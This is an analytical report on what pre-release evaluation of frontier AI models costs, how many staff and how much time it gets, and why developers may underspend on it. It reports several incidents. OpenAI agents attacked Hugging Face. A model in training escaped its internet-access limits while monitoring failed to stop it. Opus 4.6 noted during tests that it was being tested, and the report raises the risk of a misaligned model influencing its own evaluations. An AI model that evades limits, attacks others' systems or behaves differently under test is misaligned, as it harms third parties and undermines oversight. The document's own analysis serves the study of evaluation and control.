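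A second approach is to stop testing once the answer is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that tracks the range of plausible values for a model's score and stops testing when this range is narrow enough or has stabilized. The evaluator sets these conditions in advance, and a good score alone does not end the test, so the tool avoids the bias of adding trials until a system passes. In AISI's experiments, it cut the planned number of trials by between 57% and 97% without affecting the estimates.

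AISI ran those experiments on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, which consist of questions rather than long agent tasks. It expects smaller savings where evaluators had planned few trials. Rare events are also a problem, because evaluators testing for a dangerous ability may be looking for a single success. The tool therefore requires more data when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%. Even with the tool, proving that a failure rate is very low still takes tens of thousands of trials without a failure.

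*EarlyEval* shortens individual runs. Shi, Sun and colleagues trained a program on earlier agents' runs to predict whether a new agent will pass or fail, and they end the run when its confidence score is high enough. This saved 13% to 26% of the agents' steps on three benchmarks. The predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time, and an agent's overall score typically changed by one or two points. The method needs past runs, which a new benchmark will not have. It would also be risky for safety tests, because an agent stopped early might have done something harmful later in the run.

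Sharing results would let evaluators avoid paying for the same test twice. The Every Eval Ever project gives them a common format for publishing detailed results, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that reusing those results could save more than every technique for shrinking tests. But a new model has no past results to share, so the savings come mostly from not retesting older models for comparison. To reuse a result, evaluators also need to know which scaffold, settings and model version produced it. Publishing full logs can also leak the test questions.

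Developers can also have AI write the tests, as Jackson and colleagues did. People then spend less time writing and more time checking, but a fault that gets through can make a task impossible, as happened in ExploitGym. Canal reports that one leading developer dismissed the worry about buying software flaws, saying that its model could look for new ones on the open internet. This would be a more drastic saving, but it would set a capable hacking agent to work on other people's systems.

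### A budget for one model

The budget below is for testing one leading model before release. The quantities, the 40-hour weeks and the rate of $150 an hour for all labour are assumptions. The other prices come from the figures above, including the assumed mix of tokens.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent benchmarks | Five benchmarks, eight passes at $5,700 | $46,000 |
| Reproducing research | PaperBench, eight passes at $9,500 | $76,000 |
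| Hacking tasks | 100 tasks, ten attempts each, 50 million tokens per attempt at $1.45 per million | $73,000 |
| Rare mistakes in office work | 30,000 trials at $1.84 | $55,000 |
| Monitoring | 20% of the computing above | $50,000 |
| Evaluation staff | Ten people for 12 weeks | $720,000 |
| Security engineers | Two people for 12 weeks | $144,000 |
| Human baseline | 568 hours | $85,000 |
| Outside specialists | 1,000 hours of red teaming and grading | $150,000 |
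| Undisclosed software flaws | 20 at $75,000 | $1,500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,899,000** |

Computing makes up only about a tenth of the total, though without cached input the hacking tasks would cost $275,000 instead of $73,000. The software flaws make up about half, and without them the budget falls to $1.4 million. The developer could reuse the human baseline, and perhaps some of the flaws, for its next model. But the budget leaves out a laboratory trial with novices, the cost of building a secure test environment and any loss from launching late.

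*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million, and says that evaluation looks like "a rounding error" beside it. That is fair for a single benchmark run, but the full budget of $2.9 million would be about 3% to 6% of the training cost. Repeating all the computing on ten checkpoints would raise the total to about $5.6 million, or 6% to 11%.

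For small, specialised models, evaluation can cost far more than training. Researchers use The Well, a collection of physics and biology simulations, to test designs for models that predict how the simulated systems behave. Training one of these models can take 12 hours on a single processor. Testing a new design on the whole collection takes 80 such training runs, which cost about $2,400 in total.

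## How many people, and how much money and time, do developers give it?

Under the assumptions above, a thorough evaluation of one leading model costs about $2.9 million. People who say developers give this work too few resources can mean at least four things, and the evidence differs for each.

People who say AI developers give evaluation too few resources may mean that evaluators lack the staff, computing or time to finish the tests needed to support a claim. They may also mean that a developer does less testing than its published policies imply, or that AI developers spend a smaller share of their budgets on testing than drug or aircraft makers do. Others may mean that another dollar or day of testing would still turn up important problems. A company can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a company that spends a far smaller share than a drug maker might still finish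 every planned test, yet miss a fault that one more week would have revealed.

### People

In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests that the people working to make AI safe could all fit on one transatlantic flight, and that spending on safety roles is tiny compared with spending on more powerful systems. Olson calls the estimate rough. Any such estimate depends heavily on which jobs count as safety work, and job titles are a poor guide.

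A count of safety staff may also overstate how many people test for dangerous abilities and understate how many people test models at all. It includes researchers who study a model's internal workings, policy advisers, and engineers who train models to refuse dangerous requests, all of whom may never run an evaluation. It would probably leave out an engineer who measures whether a coding agent's fixes work, even though that engineer evaluates outputs every day.

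If the airliner holds 400 people and four labs share them equally, each lab has 100. The budget above was for ten evaluators and two security engineers working on one model for 12 weeks. If 25 of a lab's 100 people did that kind of work, it could run about two such programmes at once. That might be enough for a lab that launched two models a year, but not for one that launched a new model every few weeks and wanted to test several checkpoints of each.

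People whom the developer doesn't employ do some of the work. More than 70 experts from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, spent several weeks attacking GPT-5 before its release. Most developers also outsource the labelling and grading of outputs, which takes large numbers of people. Elon Musk's company xAI is an exception. It was advertising 27 such jobs in March 2026, according to Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

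Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related roles made up 31% of vacancies at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 chip development vacancies were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 vacancies, including about 200 in sales and 50 in research.

These figures show where the companies want to grow fastest, but they are little help in measuring evaluation staffing. The analysis has no category for evaluation jobs, so some would count as research and others as engineering or policy. One listing may also lead to ten hires or to none, and an evaluation team can grow even while sales takes a larger share of the listings.

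Evaluation hiring seems to be growing. The vacancies have titles such as red teamer, preparedness researcher and evaluation infrastructure engineer, so a search for "AI safety" would miss many of them. A reliable count would require reading the job descriptions, and some jobs would still be borderline. For example, Anthropic was recruiting engineers to build highly realistic settings for training agents. The same engineers could build a simulated office for a test, and a training setting often contains an automatic grader.

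Published research is another possible measure of effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses an AI model to estimate from the titles of companies' publications whether each one concerns safety. The results are hard to compare across companies because Google DeepMind's come from an index of papers, while the others' come from posts on the companies' websites. Publications are an especially weak guide to effort on evaluation, since much of that work goes into system cards or stays private.

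### Money

No developer appears to have published what it spends on evaluation. Anthropic has come closest, because it had to disclose its finances when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that being a public benefit corporation is consistent with its commitment to AI safety. This legal form requires the company to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects, but it sets no minimum for testing.

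Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer, according to R&D World. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same six months, against revenue of $16.286 billion. These two costs overlap, because much of the computing is for research. Neither figure separates safety from other work, let alone evaluation from the rest of safety. Epoch AI divides the spending of three AI companies into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, but it cannot separate out staff spending for Anthropic.

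Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of its research computing from July 13 to 20, 2026, and that research led by AI agents took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three ways to track that pace, including how a company divides up its computing.

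Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a leading model does, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so the six per cent share may make the safety effort look smaller than it is. For example, a red teamer who spends a week thinking up attacks uses few processors. The share also covers a single week, which may not have been typical, and includes all safety work, not just evaluation.

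If all of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 had gone to research, and safety work's 6% share in the July week was typical, safety work would have used about $540 million. The true figure must be lower, because Anthropic also uses computers to serve its customers. But the computing in the budget above cost only $300,000, so even a hundredth of $540 million would pay for it 18 times. If Anthropic's ordinary evaluations were short of computing, the cause would more likely be how managers allocate processors than a lack of money.

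Staff cost more than budgeted. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's employees each cost it more than $100,000 per month. At that rate, the 12 evaluators and security engineers would cost $3.3 million instead of $864,000, and the whole evaluation would cost about $5.4 million. Anthropic spent that total on research and development roughly every two and a half hours in the first half of 2026.

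This is a far smaller share than the 3% to 6% calculated earlier, because that calculation compared evaluation with the cost of training one model, whereas the research budget also pays for failed experiments, researchers' salaries and every other model. Neither percentage measures what Anthropic actually spends on testing, but both show that it could afford much more than the budget above. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and, in the first half of the year, took in $3.9 billion more than it spent. Mowshowitz also thinks that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to make the company look as normal as possible to investors.

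Percentages can mislead when a budget grows as fast as Anthropic's. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. To keep a constant share, safety teams would have to use four times as much computing every year. A team that doubled its use each year would run twice as many tests as the year before, but its share would halve.

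### The comparison with drug trials

In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, mxschons, a physician who has worked on clinical trials, argues that drug companies devote 50% to 90% of their research and development spending to safety and quality, while AI companies devote a low single-digit percentage. mxschons breaks down the cost of a typical $1 billion drug as follows.

| Item | Cost | What it pays for |
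|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | $335 million | Finding out whether the drug is safe and whether it works |
| Failed candidates | $330 million | Drugs that the company abandoned, mostly because they were unsafe or did not work |
| Preclinical work | $225 million | Laboratory and animal experiments, and small early batches |
| Process development and manufacturing | $100 million | Making the drug to a strict standard |

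mxschons reaches 50% or more only by counting most of these items as safety and quality. But clinical trials also test whether a drug works, and many failed candidates were safe but ineffective. A fair AI equivalent would therefore include every test of how well a model works, along with the training runs that a developer abandoned after poor results. The low single-digit figure for AI seems to count only safety testing. It is also weakly supported, because it comes from unnamed industry insiders and an estimate that ChatGPT cost $100 million to develop. Applying the same definition to both industries would narrow the gap, though nobody has the figures to say by how much.

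Drug testing is also expensive for reasons that don't apply to software. A company can only learn what a drug does to people by giving it to them and waiting, and the clinical phase usually takes six or seven years, or 13 for cancer drugs. The cost of tying up money for that long makes up a quarter to a half of each item in the table. A developer can ask a model a question thousands of times in an afternoon, and can correct or withdraw the model after launch. Laws also require drug trials, so the drug industry's spending reflects what regulators demand more than what companies would choose.

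In other ways the comparison makes AI developers look better than they should. Drug trials test whether a medicine harms the patients who take it, and hardly ever whether someone could use it to hurt other people. AI developers have to test for both kinds of harm. They also sell one model for almost any purpose and replace it within months, whereas a drug company may market its product only for the uses it has tested and must run new studies if it changes the drug.

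mxschons calculates what trial-like evidence about misuse would cost. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 groups with $1 million each could get a dangerous capability out of a model. By the same rule as for clean trials, it would need about 3,000 attempts without a success, at $1 million each, or $3 billion in total. A late-stage drug trial costs about $30 million. The sum would have been absurd for a model that cost $100 million, but it is less than a third of what Anthropic spent on research and development in six months. It would still be a poor use of the money. Most of the 3,000 groups would try the same things, and the result would apply to one model with one set of safeguards.

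As a minimum, mxschons suggests spending one dollar on assurance for every ten spent on training. A model that cost $100 million to train would then get $10 million for assurance, nearly twice the $5.4 million calculated above. The ratio is a judgement rather than a finding, but if developers published both numbers, outsiders could check whether they met it.

After a brief investigation, mxschons estimated that aircraft makers spend about as much on testing and quality as on manufacturing. Both comparisons support the view that AI developers spend a smaller share on assurance than older hazardous industries do, but they don't establish the right share for AI, which depends on how harmful the models are and how much each test reveals.

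### Time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported complaints from eight people who had tested OpenAI's models, some employees and some outsiders. They were given days for work that used to take months, according to TechBriefly's summary, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), and one tester called the change "a recipe for disaster". GPT-4's testers had six months and found some of its worrying capabilities only after two. Some testers of o3, which was about to launch, had less than a week.

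These accounts were anonymous, but published records partly confirm them. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects testing periods from system cards and evaluators' reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table below adds the ten business days that METR had with Mythos 5.1. CAISI is the American counterpart of Britain's AISI. Apollo Research, which tests for misaligned behaviour, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, are independent organisations.

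| Model | Launch | Testers | Time documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about seven months before launch |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red teamers | About ten weeks before launch |
| o1-mini and o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 12 and 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
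| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; access began four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
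| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI; CAISI; Apollo Research | Three working days; one week; no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | METR | Ten business days |

The documented periods shortened most between GPT-4o and o1, in the summer of 2024. Since then, most have lasted between one and three weeks, with no steady decline. Part of the drop may reflect a change in what companies report. The early entries describe whole programmes in which many experts tried successive versions of a model, while the later ones mostly describe a single organisation's access.

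Testers of the same model can get quite different amounts of time. METR had two or three weeks with o3, while some others had less than a week. The table may also be unrepresentative, because many system cards mention outside tests without saying how long they took, and a company might be more willing to disclose a long period than a short one. An evaluator given access seven days before launch also has less than seven days for testing, since it has to set up the tests and write up the results. Of the periods since o1, only GPT-5's four weeks of access reach the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most such tests.

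Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of testers running short of time. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on February 5. In early tests, the model's outputs often included remarks that it was being tested, so Apollo would have needed new experiments to learn much about how it behaves outside tests. Apollo expected these to take a long time and decided not to give a formal assessment. This evaluation was under-resourced if the standard is whether evaluators could finish the tests that a claim requires. A few more days might not have been enough, because Apollo still had to develop the experiments.

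Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 4.6 system card that its own staff, also under time pressure, used the model through Claude Code to debug the evaluation software and analyse results. The company recognises that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. The lack of time therefore made the testing less independent as well as shorter.

Later reports suggest the pressure has continued. In July 2026 Axios reported that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks to do their work, and AISI ran out of time with Astra.

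Limits on how fast testers can use a model reduce how much testing they can do in a short period. Axios reports that outside researchers often have to share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. The hacking tests in the budget above would use 50 billion tokens (100 tasks, ten attempts per task, 50 million tokens per attempt). With a cap of two million tokens a minute, they would take more than 17 days of continuous running, and testers with three days could finish about a sixth of them. Raising the cap would help these testers as much as adding two weeks, without delaying the launch.

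Some testing cannot be done faster, whatever the cap. The laboratory trial with novices took its participants eight weeks. Since GPT-4o, no outside tester in the table has had a model for that long before launch, so such evidence has to come from earlier models or arrive after release.

Outsiders have had longer access for other purposes. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks between mid-August and late October 2026 and could also interview staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR was studying how fast the company is improving its models and did not have to finish before a launch. It estimated that models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. If new models also arrive twice as fast, evaluators need twice the capacity to give each one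 the same attention.

METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Despite the 11 weeks spent on the assessment, readers therefore have to take more of the conclusions on trust than METR did.

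### How developers answer the complaint

TechBriefly reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the company's balance between speed and thoroughness. Developers can point to three features of their testing in support.

Developers test throughout development, so the last few days before launch are only part of the work. GPT-4o's red teamers, for example, had access to successive versions from early March 2024. This is a good answer to concerns about short final testing if the released model closely resembles the last version that evaluators tested thoroughly. But the people who spoke to the Financial Times complained that OpenAI sometimes tested less advanced versions than the public received, or cited an earlier model's results instead of testing the new one. Later training can add an ability or weaken a refusal, so a developer needs to repeat at least the most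 important tests on the final version.

Automation also lets evaluators do more testing in a day. No team of human readers could have done the equivalent of OpenAI's simulation of Astra's coding work in the months OpenAI had to test GPT-4. With ready-made tests and a model to judge the answers, an evaluator can run a large set of questions overnight. Comparing six months with one week therefore exaggerates how much testing has shrunk. Automation helps least with new problems, as Apollo found with Opus 4.6, and with tests that need people, such as expert red teaming.

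The third reply is that counts of safety staff leave out the large teams that test whether a product works. This is right for accuracy and quality. A wrong answer about a medicine dose is both a safety problem and a product fault, so commercial teams have good reason to look for it. The reply is less persuasive for weapons, hacking or loss of control, which ordinary customers rarely notice and product teams do not look for. A developer can therefore have a large evaluation workforce and still have too few people working on the most serious risks. Outsiders can't tell whether this is happening without figures for each kind of testing.

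### Measured against developers' own promises

In their safety policies, developers mostly promise judgements and safeguards. A company might commit to deciding before launch whether a model has reached a capability threshold, without saying how many people or days the decision needs. This makes it hard to show that a developer has spent less than its policy implies. Outside testing is also largely voluntary, so a developer does not necessarily break a promise when an assessment is missing, as Apollo's was for Opus 4.6.

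In 2023 OpenAI said it would give 20% of the computing power it had then secured to its Superalignment team, which was researching how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team the following year. The pledge was for research, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI meant to devote to testing its products. It also isn't comparable to Anthropic's 6%, because the two companies measured different things. For outsiders to check such a promise, a company would have to specify the amount, the period it covers and the work that counts.

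### Would more testing find more?

Extra spending teaches evaluators more on some tests than on others. Judging by AISI's experiment with larger token budgets, it would help them a lot in finding the limits of a model's mathematical ability, but hardly at all in checking its medical answers.

Extra testers have been useful, since outsiders caught incidents that Anthropic's own alignment tests had missed. GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its worrying capabilities, and no outside tester in the table since GPT-4o has had that long before launch. Today's testers don't necessarily miss as much, because they know better what to look for and bring ready-made tests, but it is unknown what a second month with Opus 4.6 would have revealed.

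Anthropic's monitoring figures allow a rough estimate of what more human review would cost. According to IT之家, an automatic system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious go to a person. If each takes half an hour to read, that is 25 hours of work a week. Reading 1,000 a week would take about 12 more full-time reviewers and cost roughly $1.2 million a month at Anthropic's average cost per employee. If the extra 950 were drawn at random from the transcripts that no person currently sees, reviewers would soon learn how often the automatic ranking misses something serious.

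## Why would a developer spend too little on evaluation?

Anthropic could easily afford more evaluation, so if a developer of its size tested too little, the reason would not be a shortage of money. The developer would more likely be trying to avoid a late launch.

### Delay costs the developer, but others bear most of the harm

Suppose a model is ready to launch and its evaluators ask for another week. The extra tests would cost $2 million and the delay would cost the developer $70 million in profit, for a total of $72 million. The evaluators think there is a 5% chance that the model has a fault that would do $20 billion of damage, and a 20% chance that the extra tests would catch such a fault in time, so the tests have a 1% chance of preventing the damage. If the damage happened, the developer would bear $1 billion of it through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, and other people would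 bear the remaining $19 billion.

value of testing to the developer = 1% × $1 billion = $10 million

value of testing to society = 1% × $20 billion = $200 million

On average, the extra week leaves the developer $62 million worse off and society as a whole $128 million better off. A developer that cares only about its profits will launch without waiting. It would wait only if the chance of preventing the loss were above 7.2%, but waiting is worthwhile for society if that chance is above 0.36%. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders, such as pollution, an externality.

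Almost all the cost in this example comes from the delay. If the evaluators could run the same tests during training, without delaying the launch, the developer would have good reason to pay $2 million for a benefit of $10 million. The high cost of delay fits the evidence that testers have been short of time.

A cost of $72 million is modest for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz. That is about $1.3 billion of revenue and $140 million of operating profit a week. Each week of delay to a launch costs only part of this, because customers keep paying for the older models.

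The example shows how private and social interests can differ, but its numbers are invented. If the chance of preventing the loss were 0.1%, the week would be worth only $20 million to society, and launching on time would be right. Lost profit is also an imperfect measure of what a delay costs society. Society loses little if customers buy from a rival instead, but customers who go without may lose more than the developer does. Some managers also care about harm to strangers, so they may test more than would maximize profit.

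The gap grows with the size of the disaster, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could cover the whole $20 billion, but only a small part of the damage from a $2 trillion catastrophe.

### Rivals shorten each other's schedules

Competition makes waiting more expensive. Suppose the developer would lose $64 million of the $70 million in profit to a rival that launches on time, and only $6 million from selling the model a week later. The rival faces the same choice. The table shows how much the developer gains or loses on average, compared with both companies launching on time.

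| | Rival tests for another week | Rival launches on time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests for another week | Gains $2 million | Loses $62 million |
| Developer launches on time | Gains $64 million | No change |

The developer makes more money by launching on time, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both launch on time, although each would make $2 million more if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

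The companies' statements about slowing down are consistent with this. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the whole industry to slow down, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has backed the plan. But Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would take both positions, but so would one that did not want to slow down and expected the others to refuse.

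Falling behind seems to cost developers revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing for the company and blames partly on a period when its models were less useful than its rivals'. Rivalry between countries may add to the pressure. Miles Brundage, an early member of OpenAI's safety staff who has since left, argued for cooperating with China on AI safety. He warned that a "zero-sum mentality" makes companies more likely to cut corners, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

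Still, a developer isn't always racing a rival. If nobody else is about to launch, waiting costs $8 million in the example and brings a benefit of $10 million, so even a selfish developer would wait. Competition also hurts a company whose model fails in ways that customers notice. Developers do sometimes accept delays. OpenAI held back parts of GPT-6 Astra, and it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

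### Preventing a failure earns little credit

If the head of evaluation persuades the company to delay a launch by a week, the delay might prevent nothing in 99 cases out of 100. In the other case it prevents a disaster, but colleagues see only a fixed bug and a late launch. A researcher who raises the model's score on a hard benchmark has a number for the launch announcement. If promotion depends on visible results, ambitious people will prefer building models to testing them.

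The best-known study of such preferences in machine learning, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan et al., 2021), draws on interviews with 53 people who were building AI for fields such as health and credit in India, Africa and the United States. Some 92% had seen poor data cause problems that surfaced later, partly, the paper argues, because building models brought prestige and preparing data did not. Hard tests also depend on carefully prepared data, so they may suffer from the same neglect, but the interviews predate ChatGPT and did not focus on evaluation teams. Van der Maden and colleagues provide more direct evidence from more recent interviews with 19 product builders, ten of whom had to campaign for resources or attention for evaluation.

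Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, described a similar order of priorities when he left in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). However, the team did research rather than product testing.

Outside testers are in an even weaker position. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks this leads to both short testing periods and limited access. A tester who complains too loudly about having only three days with a model may be refused access to the next one.

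The status problem affects some kinds of evaluation more than others. Developers fill their launch announcements with benchmark scores, so colleagues can see the work of a team whose test highlights a new model's strengths. People who look for rare and dangerous behaviour have the least to show. Evidence on pay is weaker than evidence on status, partly because advertised salaries leave out company shares.

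OpenAI has reorganised in a way that might help. Johannes Heidecke, who defended the company's testing schedule in 2025, has left, and Mia Glaese now leads work across research and safety. OpenAI told WIRED that safety work should be integrated with model development and have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. Evaluators who work beside the people building a model may hear about problems sooner and get processors more easily. But they may also find it harder to object if the same manager is responsible for both the tests and the model's progress.

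### Training teams want the same people

The engineers who build realistic settings for training agents could instead build simulated offices for testing them. The same office can't properly serve both purposes, because a model trained in it may score well just by having learned that particular office.

An engineer who builds 100 simulated tasks for agents has to decide whether to use each one for training or evaluation. Training tasks improve the next model, which the company can sell, while evaluation tasks show how the model behaves and may delay its release. A manager under pressure to keep up with rivals therefore has a reason to favour training.

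Anthropic's recruitment of engineers to build realistic training settings fits this account, but it doesn't show that evaluation teams lost anyone. A count of people moving in each direction between evaluation and training teams would be better evidence.

Demand from training teams also helps evaluators, because those teams pay for simulated computers, grading software and experienced engineers. Evaluators can reuse the software with new tasks. The shortage is likely to last longest for specialists such as virologists, whom training teams also want.

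### The case for learning from real use

Some developers have a principled reason for not trying to find every fault before release. OpenAI follows an approach it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, watches what goes wrong, improves the safeguards and applies the lessons to the next model. If real use reveals faults better than tests do, a developer may be right to spend less on testing before launch and more on monitoring afterward.

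OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out the reasoning. The company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. In that case, developers could learn little of use from today's systems unless they treated them with exaggerated caution, which is why OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. Developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe, while the public gets time to adapt. OpenAI therefore argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

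Rare failures are easier to find in real use than in testing, which supports OpenAI's position. Ruling out a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A product that handles ten million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 such failures daily, and some users would report them. Users also do things that testers don't think of. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020. About two years later, it wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that real use had exposed limitations in existing evaluations.

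More recently, OpenAI built a model to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. It concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

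This is good evidence that tests miss failures. It is weaker evidence for launching quickly, because OpenAI found these failures during restricted, closely watched use by its own staff, which is more like a long test than a public launch.

A gradual release limits damage more when the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose the $20 billion loss in the example is proportional to the number of users, and the developer first gives the model to 1% of them. If monitoring catches the fault at that stage, the loss is $200 million. But if a single user could do the full $20 billion of damage with the model's help, a 1% release offers much less protection. OpenAI accepts that some models may be too risky for general release, and says it might test them in controlled settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies that the AI develops.

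Even those restrictions come too late when a model does harm during development, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

### David Robinson's objection

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in autumn 2026. In three and a half years there, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. He explained why he resigned in an October essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

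Robinson agrees that OpenAI has thrived by finding problems and then fixing them, but he objects that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example. He also describes a later failure, after OpenAI had tightened its security, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of his essay and the reaction to it. A model in training got round limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down as designed.

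Robinson also cites a warning from Paul Christiano, a researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano wrote that rapid progress creates a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future. If that is right, Robinson argues, developers have to get things nearly right the first time, because they may have no chance to fix anything after such a failure.

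Robinson proposes running AI companies more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI says in its statement of principles that it draws on the layered defences of the aerospace and nuclear industries, but Robinson writes that he never met a colleague there who had experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Training teams have less use for such people, so hiring them would also avoid much of the competition for talent. They could design procedures and backups, but they could not replace the engineers who write hard tests for AI.

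Robinson thinks more staff and time would not be enough. He calls the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse", and he wants a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models. He also says the company was hard to change from within, and that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" between launches that they seldom had time even to consider large changes. He concludes that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside.

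OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Pusateri listed changes under way, including tighter security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that can catch worrying behaviour earlier in training.

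The pauses and the shelved launch support the first part of that reply. The list of changes is a weaker answer to Robinson, because he complains that OpenAI strengthens its safeguards after something has gone wrong. Neither side thinks tests can find everything, and OpenAI calls testing before deployment essential. They disagree mainly about whether there will be time to learn from the next serious failure. OpenAI's survival of past failures can't settle that, because the failure Robinson fears would be the first of its kind.

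Some readers questioned Robinson's motives, and he acknowledges hiring a public relations firm. Commenters quoted by 凤凰网 wanted people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Others replied that being rich enough to speak freely does not make a person wrong. Robinson's testimony is strongest on what he saw directly, such as the pace of work and the backgrounds of his colleagues. It does not show how much more testing OpenAI should do.

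### Pressures to test more

Business customers, however, give developers a direct financial reason to test for quality. A bank or a law firm can try several models on its own work and switch if one keeps making mistakes. Anthropic's weaker third quarter suggests that customers do respond to quality. OpenAI observed in its early account of deployment that basic safety research also makes models more useful commercially. For example, a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

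Failures also cost developers money. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, at more than $500,000 a day. Eleven days of that review would cost more than a thorough evaluation of one model, which might cost $5.4 million based on Anthropic's staff costs.

Lawsuits can raise the developer's share of the loss. In the example, the developer would choose the extra week if it expected to bear more than 36% ($7.2 billion) of the $20 billion loss. But a court may not be able to trace an attack to one model's advice, and a judgment may come years after the managers who chose the launch date have left.

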